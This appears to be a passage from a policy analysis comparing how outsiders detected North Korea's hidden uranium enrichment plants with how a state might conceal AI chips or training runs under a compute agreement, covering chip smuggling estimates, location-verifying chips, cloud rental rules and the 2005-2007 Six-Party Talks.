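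In 2007 North Korea gave American officials samples of aluminium tubing to support its claim that it had not bought the tubes for centrifuges, but US laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on them. In 2008 American analysts found more traces on some of the 18,000 pages of Yongbyon records that North Korea had handed over to document its plutonium production. The results were embarrassing for North Korea, which denied enriching uranium, but they were not conclusive because the particles could have come from Pakistani equipment. Analysts also could not determine the size or location of a plant from contamination on paper.

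North Korea then stopped denying that it was pursuing uranium enrichment. In June 2009, two months after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it would begin enriching uranium, and in September it said its experiments were nearly complete. In November 2010 it showed its centrifuge hall to an American group that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The hall was in a building at the Yongbyon fuel plant, which North Korea had declared in 1992.

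The hosts told the group that construction had started in April 2009, the month the inspectors left. They said the hall had roughly 2,000 centrifuges, linked in six groups called cascades, and was running and producing low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel. North Korea must have had considerable practice to install that many delicate machines in 19 months, so an earlier plant somewhere else seemed likely.

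From early 2012, the IAEA observed signs that the hall was operating, including working cooling units. An analyst who did not already know what the building contained would have learned much less from those units.

### The argument over Kangson

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California publicly identified Kangson as a probable enrichment plant in 2018. Lair and Lewis, who work at the institute, date the site's completion to 2003. Others doubted that it was an enrichment plant. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued in 2020 that it looked more like a workshop for making centrifuge parts.

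The IAEA itself was careful about identifying Kangson as an enrichment site. In its report for 2020, it noted that Kangson was built before the hall at Yongbyon and that the two share some characteristics. This would fit the agency's chronology "if the Kangson complex is a centrifuge enrichment facility". By August 2024, the agency had made no firmer assessment.

The following month, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking through a centrifuge hall, and in January 2025 they published photographs of another. Lair and Lewis matched the first set to Kangson and the second to Yongbyon. By June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, was openly referring to "the Kangson enrichment plant". The 2018 identification was right, but the IAEA took about seven more years to adopt it. The agency was slow, but a false accusation from it would have done more damage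 than one from a university.

North Korea had meanwhile enlarged the plant with an annex. IAEA analysts saw construction start in February 2024 and the exterior finished by early April. The agency later saw indications that the annex had begun operating in January 2026.

### Yongbyon's second plant

In June 2025 Grossi told the agency's Board that a new building at Yongbyon resembled Kangson in its dimensions and features. Lair and Lewis had been watching what was probably the same building, and measured its central hall at about 95 metres by 24. The first two enrichment halls at Yongbyon are 93 metres long, as are the original halls at Kahuta. A hall's length is weak evidence by itself, but quite persuasive when it recurs in two countries that used the same supplier's machines. Beyond Parallel (2025), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, still wanted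 more information before confirming the building's purpose.

More clues appeared as builders equipped the facility. Kurs' *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) lists power supplies, emergency generators and cooling equipment, some of which seemed to be running by early 2026.

On 3 June 2026 state media reported that Kim had visited a newly opened factory for nuclear materials, without revealing its location. Five days later, Grossi said that the interior shown in state media's pictures was consistent with the new building at Yongbyon, according to Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). In its report of 28 August, the agency identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant after comparing the pictures with satellite images taken during construction. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium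 Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026), the pictures showed cascades on both floors, and the agency judged that the building could hold up to 28 cascades.

Grossi told the Board on 18 November that North Korea had started building a further extension to Yongbyon's original enrichment plant in mid-September. Its exterior was complete by late October, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) notes that NK Pro, a specialist news service, had spotted the work in September.

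The Yongbyon case does not show that satellites can now find any enrichment plant within weeks. Analysts already watched the site closely and knew from earlier plants what to look for. North Korea also published the decisive photographs itself, because it wants other countries to accept it as a nuclear power. A state hiding a plant in violation of an agreement it had signed would not publish such photographs, so the 21 years at Kangson are a better guide to that case than the 18 months at Yongbyon.

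### How much uranium?

VERTIC, a London research group that specialises in verification, has published an estimate of what the new plant can produce. Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* reports that the plant has about 9,184 centrifuges in 28 cascades and could make around 160 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. That would bring North Korea's total to about 375 kilograms a year, enough for fifteen weapons by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms each.

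The calculation has four inputs:

uranium per year = cascades × centrifuges per cascade × work per centrifuge ÷ work per kilogram

The unit of work is the separative work unit (SWU), which measures how much enriching a machine does. VERTIC puts national capacity at 90,900 SWU a year, a figure that appears in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). Divided by 375, this comes to about 242 SWU per kilogram. The results for the new plant then imply about 4.2 SWU per centrifuge:

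28 × 328 × 4.2 ÷ 242 ≈ 160 kilograms

Nobody outside North Korea has measured the enrichment capacity of one of its centrifuges. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2025) assumed between 3.7 and 4.7 separative work units (SWU) per centrifuge, because the machines in the photographs looked like the G2 from the outside. Hecker's hosts had claimed 8,000 SWU for 2,000 machines, or 4 each.

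The number of centrifuges per cascade matters more. In 2025, before anyone had seen inside the new plant, Lair and Lewis assumed 164, half of VERTIC's 328. With 28 cascades, that gives 4,592 machines and about 85 kilograms a year. Estimates still differed after photographs of the plant appeared. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites one expert who counts some 4,600 machines in the plant and another who puts its output at 100 to 200 kilograms.

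Part of the trouble may be that people count cascades differently. Hecker's hosts described six cascades in the first hall at Yongbyon, whereas Lair and Lewis list twelve smaller ones, with almost the same total number of centrifuges. Multiplying one source's number of cascades by another's figure for their size can easily give a total that is wrong by a factor of two.

Floor space provides a rough check on the centrifuge counts. If both floors of the new plant are the same size as the hall that Lair and Lewis measured, they cover about 4,560 square metres in total. That would allow 0.5 square metres per centrifuge under VERTIC's count and almost 1 under the lower count. Lair and Lewis's figures for North Korea's other halls give between 0.5 and 0.7 square metres per centrifuge, which favours VERTIC's count if machines fill both floors of the new plant. The two teams nearly agree about the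 older plants, at 215 kilograms a year for VERTIC and 232 for Lair and Lewis, so they disagree mainly about the new one.

VERTIC's figure also assumes that the plant runs at full capacity and makes only weapons-grade uranium. North Korea might use some of that capacity to make reactor fuel, which would lower the total. Kim's officials boasted of "more sophisticated technologies" in the new plant, which might raise it. Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026) reports that the IAEA could not confirm the number of centrifuges, their performance or how much they were running. The IAEA published no estimate of output.

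Even so, the photographs of 2024 and 2025 greatly helped analysts estimate North Korea's uranium production. Before them, VERTIC estimated that the country might have produced between 280 kilograms and 2.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by the end of 2023, a sevenfold range. Its later estimate, for the end of 2025, was up to 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes.

### What outsiders can infer

A reactor is the easiest facility to monitor from above because it gives off heat. In 2020 the IAEA had seen no steam or cooling water from the small reactor at Yongbyon since early December 2018, and called it "almost certain" that the reactor was off. It could not tell whether the spent fuel was still in the core or already in the cooling pond, where it would be a step closer to reprocessing. The reprocessing plant depends on steam from a separate building, so the agency could be almost certain that nobody was separating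 plutonium while that building was idle. The building ran in 2023, but the agency thought the steam was consistent with waste treatment or maintenance.

Centrifuges need far less cooling than a large data centre, and an operator can change the equipment that provides it. In August 2021 workers removed the cooling units from the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. An analyst who relied on those units alone would have concluded that the plant had shut down. The IAEA saw other signs that it was still running, and suggested that the plant might have a different cooling system. In September builders began an annex that enlarged the plant by about a third. A year later the IAEA could not say what the annex was for, but by 2024 it was reporting signs that the annex was operating as part of the plant.

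Old inspection records can reveal things that photographs cannot. Inspectors knew roughly how many fuel rods were left at Yongbyon in 2009, and analysts later counted the reactor's operating cycles from its cooling water. Between 2013 and 2022 the reactor needed three full loads of fuel, more than the remaining rods could have supplied. North Korea must therefore have obtained or made fuel that inspectors had never seen, though the IAEA could not determine where it came from. Inspectors usually do this kind of stocktaking on site. Doing it remotely works only while the last inspected inventory is still a useful starting point.

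The agency warns with all such findings that, without access, it cannot confirm whether a facility is operating, how it is designed or what people do inside it. It therefore reports only "indications". In 2020 it added that its knowledge of the programme was declining as activity continued without inspectors. Better satellite coverage since then has helped it notice new buildings sooner, but has added much less to its knowledge of what is inside them. Open Nuclear Network (2026) still describes the country's current inventories and the condition of its equipment as poorly documented.

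### Missed plants and false alarms

Analysts can miss fewer plants by acting on weaker evidence, but they will then suspect more buildings that contain none. For example, suppose a country has 1,000 buildings large enough for a centrifuge plant, and two of them contain one. Analysts have a test that flags 90 percent of plants and 2 percent of other buildings. On average, it will flag 1.8 plants and about 20 other buildings, so about eleven in twelve flagged buildings will not contain a plant. If analysts demand stronger evidence, they may avoid most of these false alarms but miss both plants.

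The false alarm at Kumchang-ri nearly ended the Agreed Framework. In the autumn of 1998, members of Congress threatened to stop paying for North Korea's fuel oil, partly because of the tunnels. The Clinton administration kept the $35 million it had requested, but could spend it only if the president certified that North Korea was not doing nuclear work outside the agreement. Losing the funding might have ended the freeze on plutonium production at Yongbyon. The false alarm also led to months of negotiation, the potato project and perhaps some of the food aid. Most of this was needed to gain access to the site, because neither the United States nor the IAEA had an agreed right to visit. Once inside, the team needed only two days to inspect the tunnels.

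The failure to find Kangson sooner probably did more harm. Lair and Lewis estimate that its main building can produce about 73 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. If it ran at that rate for ten of the fifteen years before researchers publicly identified it, it made 730 kilograms, enough for 29 weapons. Nobody knows how soon North Korea filled the building with working machines, so the true figure could be much lower. But the error also harmed diplomacy. The inspectors who returned in 2007 monitored the shutdown of the plutonium plants at Yongbyon, but their mandate did not cover Kangson, near Pyongyang, which was probably a second route to the bomb.

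North Korea may have another enrichment plant that inspectors have missed, or the reports of one may be another false alarm. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names Kusong, in the northwest, as a third place where North Korea is believed to enrich uranium. South Korea's unification minister spoke of four enrichment facilities in 2025, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Grossi's statement to the Board in November 2026 mentioned only Yongbyon and Kangson. The minister may have been counting separate halls at the same site, or he may have had intelligence that the IAEA lacks or does not yet trust. A visit answered a similar question at Kumchang-ri, but North Korea now says that the IAEA has no legal right to interfere in its affairs.

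## Could a state hide AI chips or a data centre?

Nobody publicly identified the uranium plant at Kangson for about fifteen years. A large AI data centre should be harder to overlook, because it uses far more electricity than a centrifuge hall and needs chips that very few companies can make. But a state breaking an AI agreement would need only enough chips for the forbidden training run, not a site as large as those leading developers use. The number of chips needed for such a run is falling quickly.

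### How much a state would have to hide

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, enough to occupy about 29,000 H100-class chips for 100 days. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so

29,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 40 megawatts

Nearly all the power a data centre uses turns into heat. The small reactor at Yongbyon, which the IAEA has monitored by satellite for years, gives off only about 20 to 25 megawatts of heat.

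As algorithms improve, a developer needs a smaller site to reach a given AI capability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the operations.

| What the state trains | H100-class chips, for 100 days | Power |
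|---|---|---|
| A model that takes 10^26 operations today | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| An equally capable model one year later | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| An equally capable model two years later | 800 | 1 megawatt |

The lower rows assume that the state has the better methods. Developers keep many of these secret, so a state that could not steal or rediscover them would need more chips. A state could also use fewer chips by taking longer. Work that needs 4,800 chips for 100 days would need about 1,300 for a year.

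The chips also do not have to be in one building. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their results from time to time. If sites work alone for an hour between exchanges, instead of about a second, they can use far slower connections than an ordinary run needs, though training becomes less efficient. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 5,000 chips taking part in such a run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Six groups of that size could hold the 29,000 chips, and each group would need about 7 megawatts.

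### The eroding threshold

A compute threshold makes sense if dangerous models need enormous training runs, but they may no longer need them. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026).

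His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can therefore miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. The recommendation is a little more credible because it is inconvenient for Anthropic.

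Lowering the threshold would mean inspectors had to watch many more sites, though, most of them doing nothing forbidden. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, drew a gloomier conclusion and called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One example is "Plan A", a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publication also helps anyone with hidden chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had spoken only of most of its models, so the strongest may well have used more compute. He guessed that one of them took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would cut this to about 10^26. If he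 is right, a secret project to match the best models still needs tens of thousands of chips for now.

An agreement could limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss tracks ability more closely than the number of operations does, but Kaplan's response to the proposal lists drawbacks, and loss leaves out everything a model learns during reinforcement learning. It also doesn't help inspectors find a hidden model, because they can at least look for chips but can't measure the loss of a model they don't know about.

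### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, and tracking still works if the owner spreads them over fifty buildings. Inspectors would first locate the chips using states' declarations, visits and factory records, then monitor them with cameras or built-in location checks.

The accounting resembles the nuclear kind:

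chips unaccounted for = (opening stock + chips made or imported) − (chips scrapped or exported + closing stock)

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Inspectors don't have to allow for measurement error, so a complete register should match the physical count exactly.

A state could evade the register when chips are added to it or removed from it. It could leave chips off its opening declaration, or report working chips as broken. A state with two million chips that claimed to have scrapped 2 percent of them in a year could hide 40,000 chips, more than enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. Inspectors would therefore need to witness the destruction or collect the remains. A state with its own chip factory could also understate the factory's output, so inspectors would need access there too.

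Nobody keeps such a register today, and the substitutes are rough. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates who owns the world's chips largely from company reports and similar sources. Its *Changelog* records that in April 2026 it corrected a spreadsheet error that had inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. A million H100s could perform 34 runs of 10^26 operations at once. An estimate that can be wrong by this much cannot reveal 29,000 missing H100s.

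### How many chips have gone missing?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the best available test of how well outsiders can track chips into a country that does not cooperate.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines the results of two methods.

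One way to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts them. It then guesses that between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling has been detected, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If all 300,000 chips had arrived, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a total of 375,000, and a rate of 10 percent would imply 3 million.

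The other method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which is fairly reassuring, although both use some of the same press reports.

Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers claimed to have about 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

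*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, which would be about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Nanos, Patel and Sherman write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. They also report that more chips leave the factories than anyone can find in data centres outside China.

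The number of chips whose location is unknown is even harder to estimate. No public source gives a global figure, but one well-documented case shows the difficulty. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many it had found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

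Epoch AI counts the 50,000 missing chips as equivalent to 111,000 H100s because most were newer models. Together they could perform 10^26 operations in 26 days. They may all have been in a warehouse, but for some time neither the manufacturer nor the US government could confirm this.

| Quantity, in H100-equivalents | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide since 2022 | About 20 million | Depends on company reports; one correction was 1 million |
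| All AI compute inside China, end of 2025 | About 2 million, implied by Epoch AI | Depends on the smuggling estimate |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Alleged in public cases | Almost 300,000 | Mostly unproven in court |
| Missing from Megaspeed's sites in the first audit | 111,000 | Nvidia says it later found nearly all |

The high and low estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million, enough for 45 forbidden training runs at the same time. If China declared its chips, outsiders could not use these estimates to tell whether the list was complete.

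Under an agreement, China could declare the smuggled chips without admitting to a breach of anything it had signed, because the smuggling broke American law, not Chinese law. Declaring them would be easier if the United States promised not to punish their owners. But sellers in China advertise restricted chips fairly openly because selling them is legal there. Once an agreement outlawed undeclared chips, the advertisements would disappear, and one of the two estimates relies on them.

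### Power, heat and satellite images

A 40-megawatt site needs a substation, backup generators and rows of cooling equipment, which are hard to conceal from satellites. Analysts can compare a building's grid power use with its owner's account of what happens inside. They can also estimate the size of openly built sites quite well. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

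Checking the electricity supply is also a good way to test claims about where chips went. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. A Bangkok firm had reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case. Grunewald points out that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has a few hundred. Someone checking the electricity supply could have doubted that the servers were staying in Thailand, but could not have worked out where they were going.

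These methods quickly become less effective as sites get smaller. Many factories use 7 megawatts, and a large hospital may use 1 or 2. If a state divides its chips among existing industrial buildings, it adds no new substation or distinctive roof, and heat from the chips blends with the buildings' other heat. It might also put them in a data centre that serves ordinary customers, where the power use and cooling equipment would look normal. Analysts recognised North Korea's later enrichment plants partly because they resembled earlier ones, but a small AI site needs no standard layout.

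Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. They consider checking for hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips a separate task that monitoring at declared sites cannot cover.

### What suppliers and customs officers know

Manufacturers know who bought their chips, and servers cross borders with paperwork. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

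Such a gap is only a clue. Nanos and colleagues found a much bigger one, with China recording 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded sending. Most of this could be innocent, because China lists the country where goods were made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships them to. The category also includes ordinary servers. Their better evidence is that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

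Company records help to show how restricted chips reach their users. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and ownership data to trace restricted chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. The chips can pass through a series of companies with no obvious link to AI. Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald describe a subsidiary of an online liquor seller selling banned servers to a drone distributor, which rented them to the AI developer Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the documents.

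Supplier information depends on the size of each order, not on how many buildings the chips end up in. One order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff. Other sellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips. Many small purchases attract less attention than one large one, so somebody would have to add up the orders from companies with a common owner. Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to investigate too closely. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have the company's servers.

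A model may carry evidence of the chips used to produce it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. This is a little like finding enriched uranium on a sample of aluminium tubing. Such traces suggest which chips a developer used, but not how many or where, and the developer could have rented them abroad. A state can also avoid the test by not releasing a model it trained in secret.

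### Insiders and visits to suspected sites

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff relatively simple to set up, since neither needs new technology. The difficulty is that both depend on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. Then

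chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99^(number of people)

If each person who knows the secret has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent with 200 people and 26 percent with 30. If fear cuts the individual chance to 0.1 percent, the chance with 200 people falls to 18 percent. The individual chance may be lower still in a country like North Korea. The calculation also assumes that people act independently, which colleagues who all fear the same police do not.

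Spreading a training run over many sites should make a leak more likely, because more electricians, guards and technicians see the equipment. But few of them need to know what the chips are calculating. A technician who saw a room full of undeclared chips could report a violation if the agreement required states to declare them, but might have nothing to report if it limited only training. This is a good argument for requiring states to declare their chips, not just large training runs.

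A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. At Kumchang-ri, an American team saw bare rock and concluded that the tunnels had never held equipment. An empty data hall would be less informative, because workers could remove the servers in days and leave behind power lines and cooling units that fit an innocent explanation. Inspectors would want to arrive within hours, so the agreement would have to give them the right to do so. A single visit could expose a whole project if the state uses one large site, but only a fiftieth of it if the state uses fifty, although the records and connections found there might lead inspectors to the rest.

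### Chips that report where they are

Inspectors would need fewer visits if chips could prove their own location. In the usual proposal, servers in known places send a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. If a chip were moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, its replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds, and the supplier would notice.

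The method reveals only a rough location, which owners may find easier to accept than a visit, and it works as well for a hundred sites as for one. Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the weak point, since anyone who extracts it from the chip can answer from somewhere else. The method would need newly made chips or an extra processor beside the old ones, and better protection against tampering than current chips have.

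A chip that stops responding to location checks may be broken, switched off or in a secret data centre. Inspectors would at least know its serial number and last confirmed location, and could demand to see it. Location checks would catch a large diversion quite early if the owner had to produce every unresponsive chip or its remains. Without that duty, inspectors would have only a long list of missing chips.

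### Computing rented abroad

A state can use AI chips without possessing them. A developer in one country can send its code and data over the internet to a data centre in another, then download the finished model. Customs officers would have no shipment to inspect, and a location check would correctly show that the chips had never moved.

Nobody seems to know how much computing Chinese companies rent this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, which is wide because cloud companies do not publish the figure. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that puts the total at 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

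ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including estimated cloud access. A second ChinaTalk analysis, by a colleague, estimated demand by counting the work that Chinese companies do, and got 2.8 million. It warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Until late 2026, US rules generally allowed this kind of rental as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

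Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires suppliers to obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

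"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For an H100 this is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the limit is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A customer limited to that size would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after two years the customer could train an equally capable model in about three and a half months.

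The rule covers distributed training by counting linked data centres as one, which works when a single operator has linked them. If a customer rents smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected companies, each company sees only its own part, and a supplier is responsible only for what it knows. Regulators would have to combine the companies' customer records. The United States has begun to collect some of this information. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires applicants for certain licences to list remote users from China and seven other places.

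Ownership is another gap. According to Greenberg Traurig, guidance from May 2026 requires a licence for chips sent to foreign branches of Chinese companies, just as for chips sent to China. But CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found Chinese owners behind two buyers inside the United States, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the country and use them from abroad.

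Under an AI agreement, a state's undeclared training run could therefore take place in another party's declared data centre. Inspectors there would find that every chip had been declared, but they would also need to know who was using the chips, so the agreement would have to count computing by user as well as by location. This may be practical. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and a duty to report large customers could start with them. A state that wanted to avoid being reported would then have to rent from smaller firms, which have less compute to offer.

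### Are chips easier to track than centrifuges?

People who favour compute agreements often argue that chips should be easier to track than centrifuges because so few factories can make them. This is true for a country like North Korea, which could copy a Pakistani centrifuge but, like almost every other state, could not make advanced chips. It would have to buy, steal or rent them, and the foreigners involved in any of these might notice.

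The argument is weaker once the chips have left the factory. Centrifuges have few buyers, so an order for several thousand is suspicious by itself, but thousands of companies have honest reasons to buy AI chips. The 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations are about 0.15 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Chips can also work together from different cities, while centrifuges have to stand in connected cascades. A state can also rent chips and use them over the internet, which it can't do with centrifuges.

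The main objection to a chip register is that, if it started today, it would rely on owners to declare the chips already sold. The usual reply is that those chips will soon be a small share of the world's compute. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, today's chips would make up about 30 percent of the total in one year and 9 percent in two.

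This reply works if the agreement is meant to keep any state from secretly overtaking the others, but not if it is meant to keep everyone below a particular level of capability, because better algorithms let the same old chips do more each year. An agreement that capped chip production would also stop the growth that makes old chips unimportant. Negotiators who want a lasting cap would therefore have to find most of the existing chips or wait for them to wear out.

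New domestic production is a smaller problem for now, but it could still supply a hidden project. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. For every million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes, 4 percent is 40,000, which is again enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. Inspectors could count the output only with China's permission, because the factories are on Chinese soil. American export controls keep Chinese chips scarce for now, but they also push China to build more of these factories, which may eventually make the chips harder to track.

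## Why did the talks of 2005 to 2019 break down over the order of steps?

By 2005 North Korea had left the NPT, reprocessed the fuel rods that inspectors had monitored until 2002, and announced that it had nuclear weapons. Its main negotiations with the United States took place within the Six-Party Talks, which China chaired. The governments could describe fairly easily what each should have at the end, but they kept disagreeing over who had to deliver what first and what each step included.

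### Action for action

In the Joint Statement of 19 September 2005 (Six-Party Talks, 2005), North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes, and to returning "at an early date" to the NPT and IAEA safeguards. The United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea and would take steps towards normal relations. All six parties agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action".

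Breaking a large exchange into small ones reduces the risk to each side. A government that hands over everything at once may get nothing in return, while one that hands over a tenth risks only that tenth and can stop if the other side doesn't reciprocate. This works only if both sides agree which action is exchanged for which, and the Joint Statement contained no schedule. It said, for example, that the parties would discuss a light-water reactor for North Korea "at an appropriate time". *For North Korea, Verifying Requires Reconciling* (Sigal, 2018) recounts that Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, implied the same day that this meant after North Korea had verifiably disarmed. North Korea answered that the reactor was a "physical guarantee" of trust, so it could hardly be left until the end.

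### The money in Macau

Four days before the Joint Statement, the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. The Macau authorities froze about $25 million, and banks elsewhere began turning away North Korean customers, including some with lawful business. Sigal quotes a US official summarizing the strategy: "Squeeze them, but keep the negotiations going." The negotiations stopped, and North Korea tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear weapon that October. Sigal, who favours engagement, treats the tests as retaliation. The sanctions made talks harder, but a country that had built a bomb also had technical reasons to test it.

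The frozen money then delayed the reactor shutdown required by the next agreement, reached in February 2007. The text does not mention the bank, but American negotiators had separately promised to settle the matter within 30 days. Almost no bank would handle the transfer, and North Korea would not shut its reactor until it had the money. The money arrived in June through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a Russian bank, two months after the 60-day deadline for the shutdown.

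### The phases of 2007

That February text, the Six-Party Talks' *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), set out the first phase. North Korea would shut and seal Yongbyon, readmit IAEA staff, and receive 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. The United States would begin the process of removing North Korea from the list of state sponsors of terrorism and lifting sanctions under the Trading with the Enemy Act.

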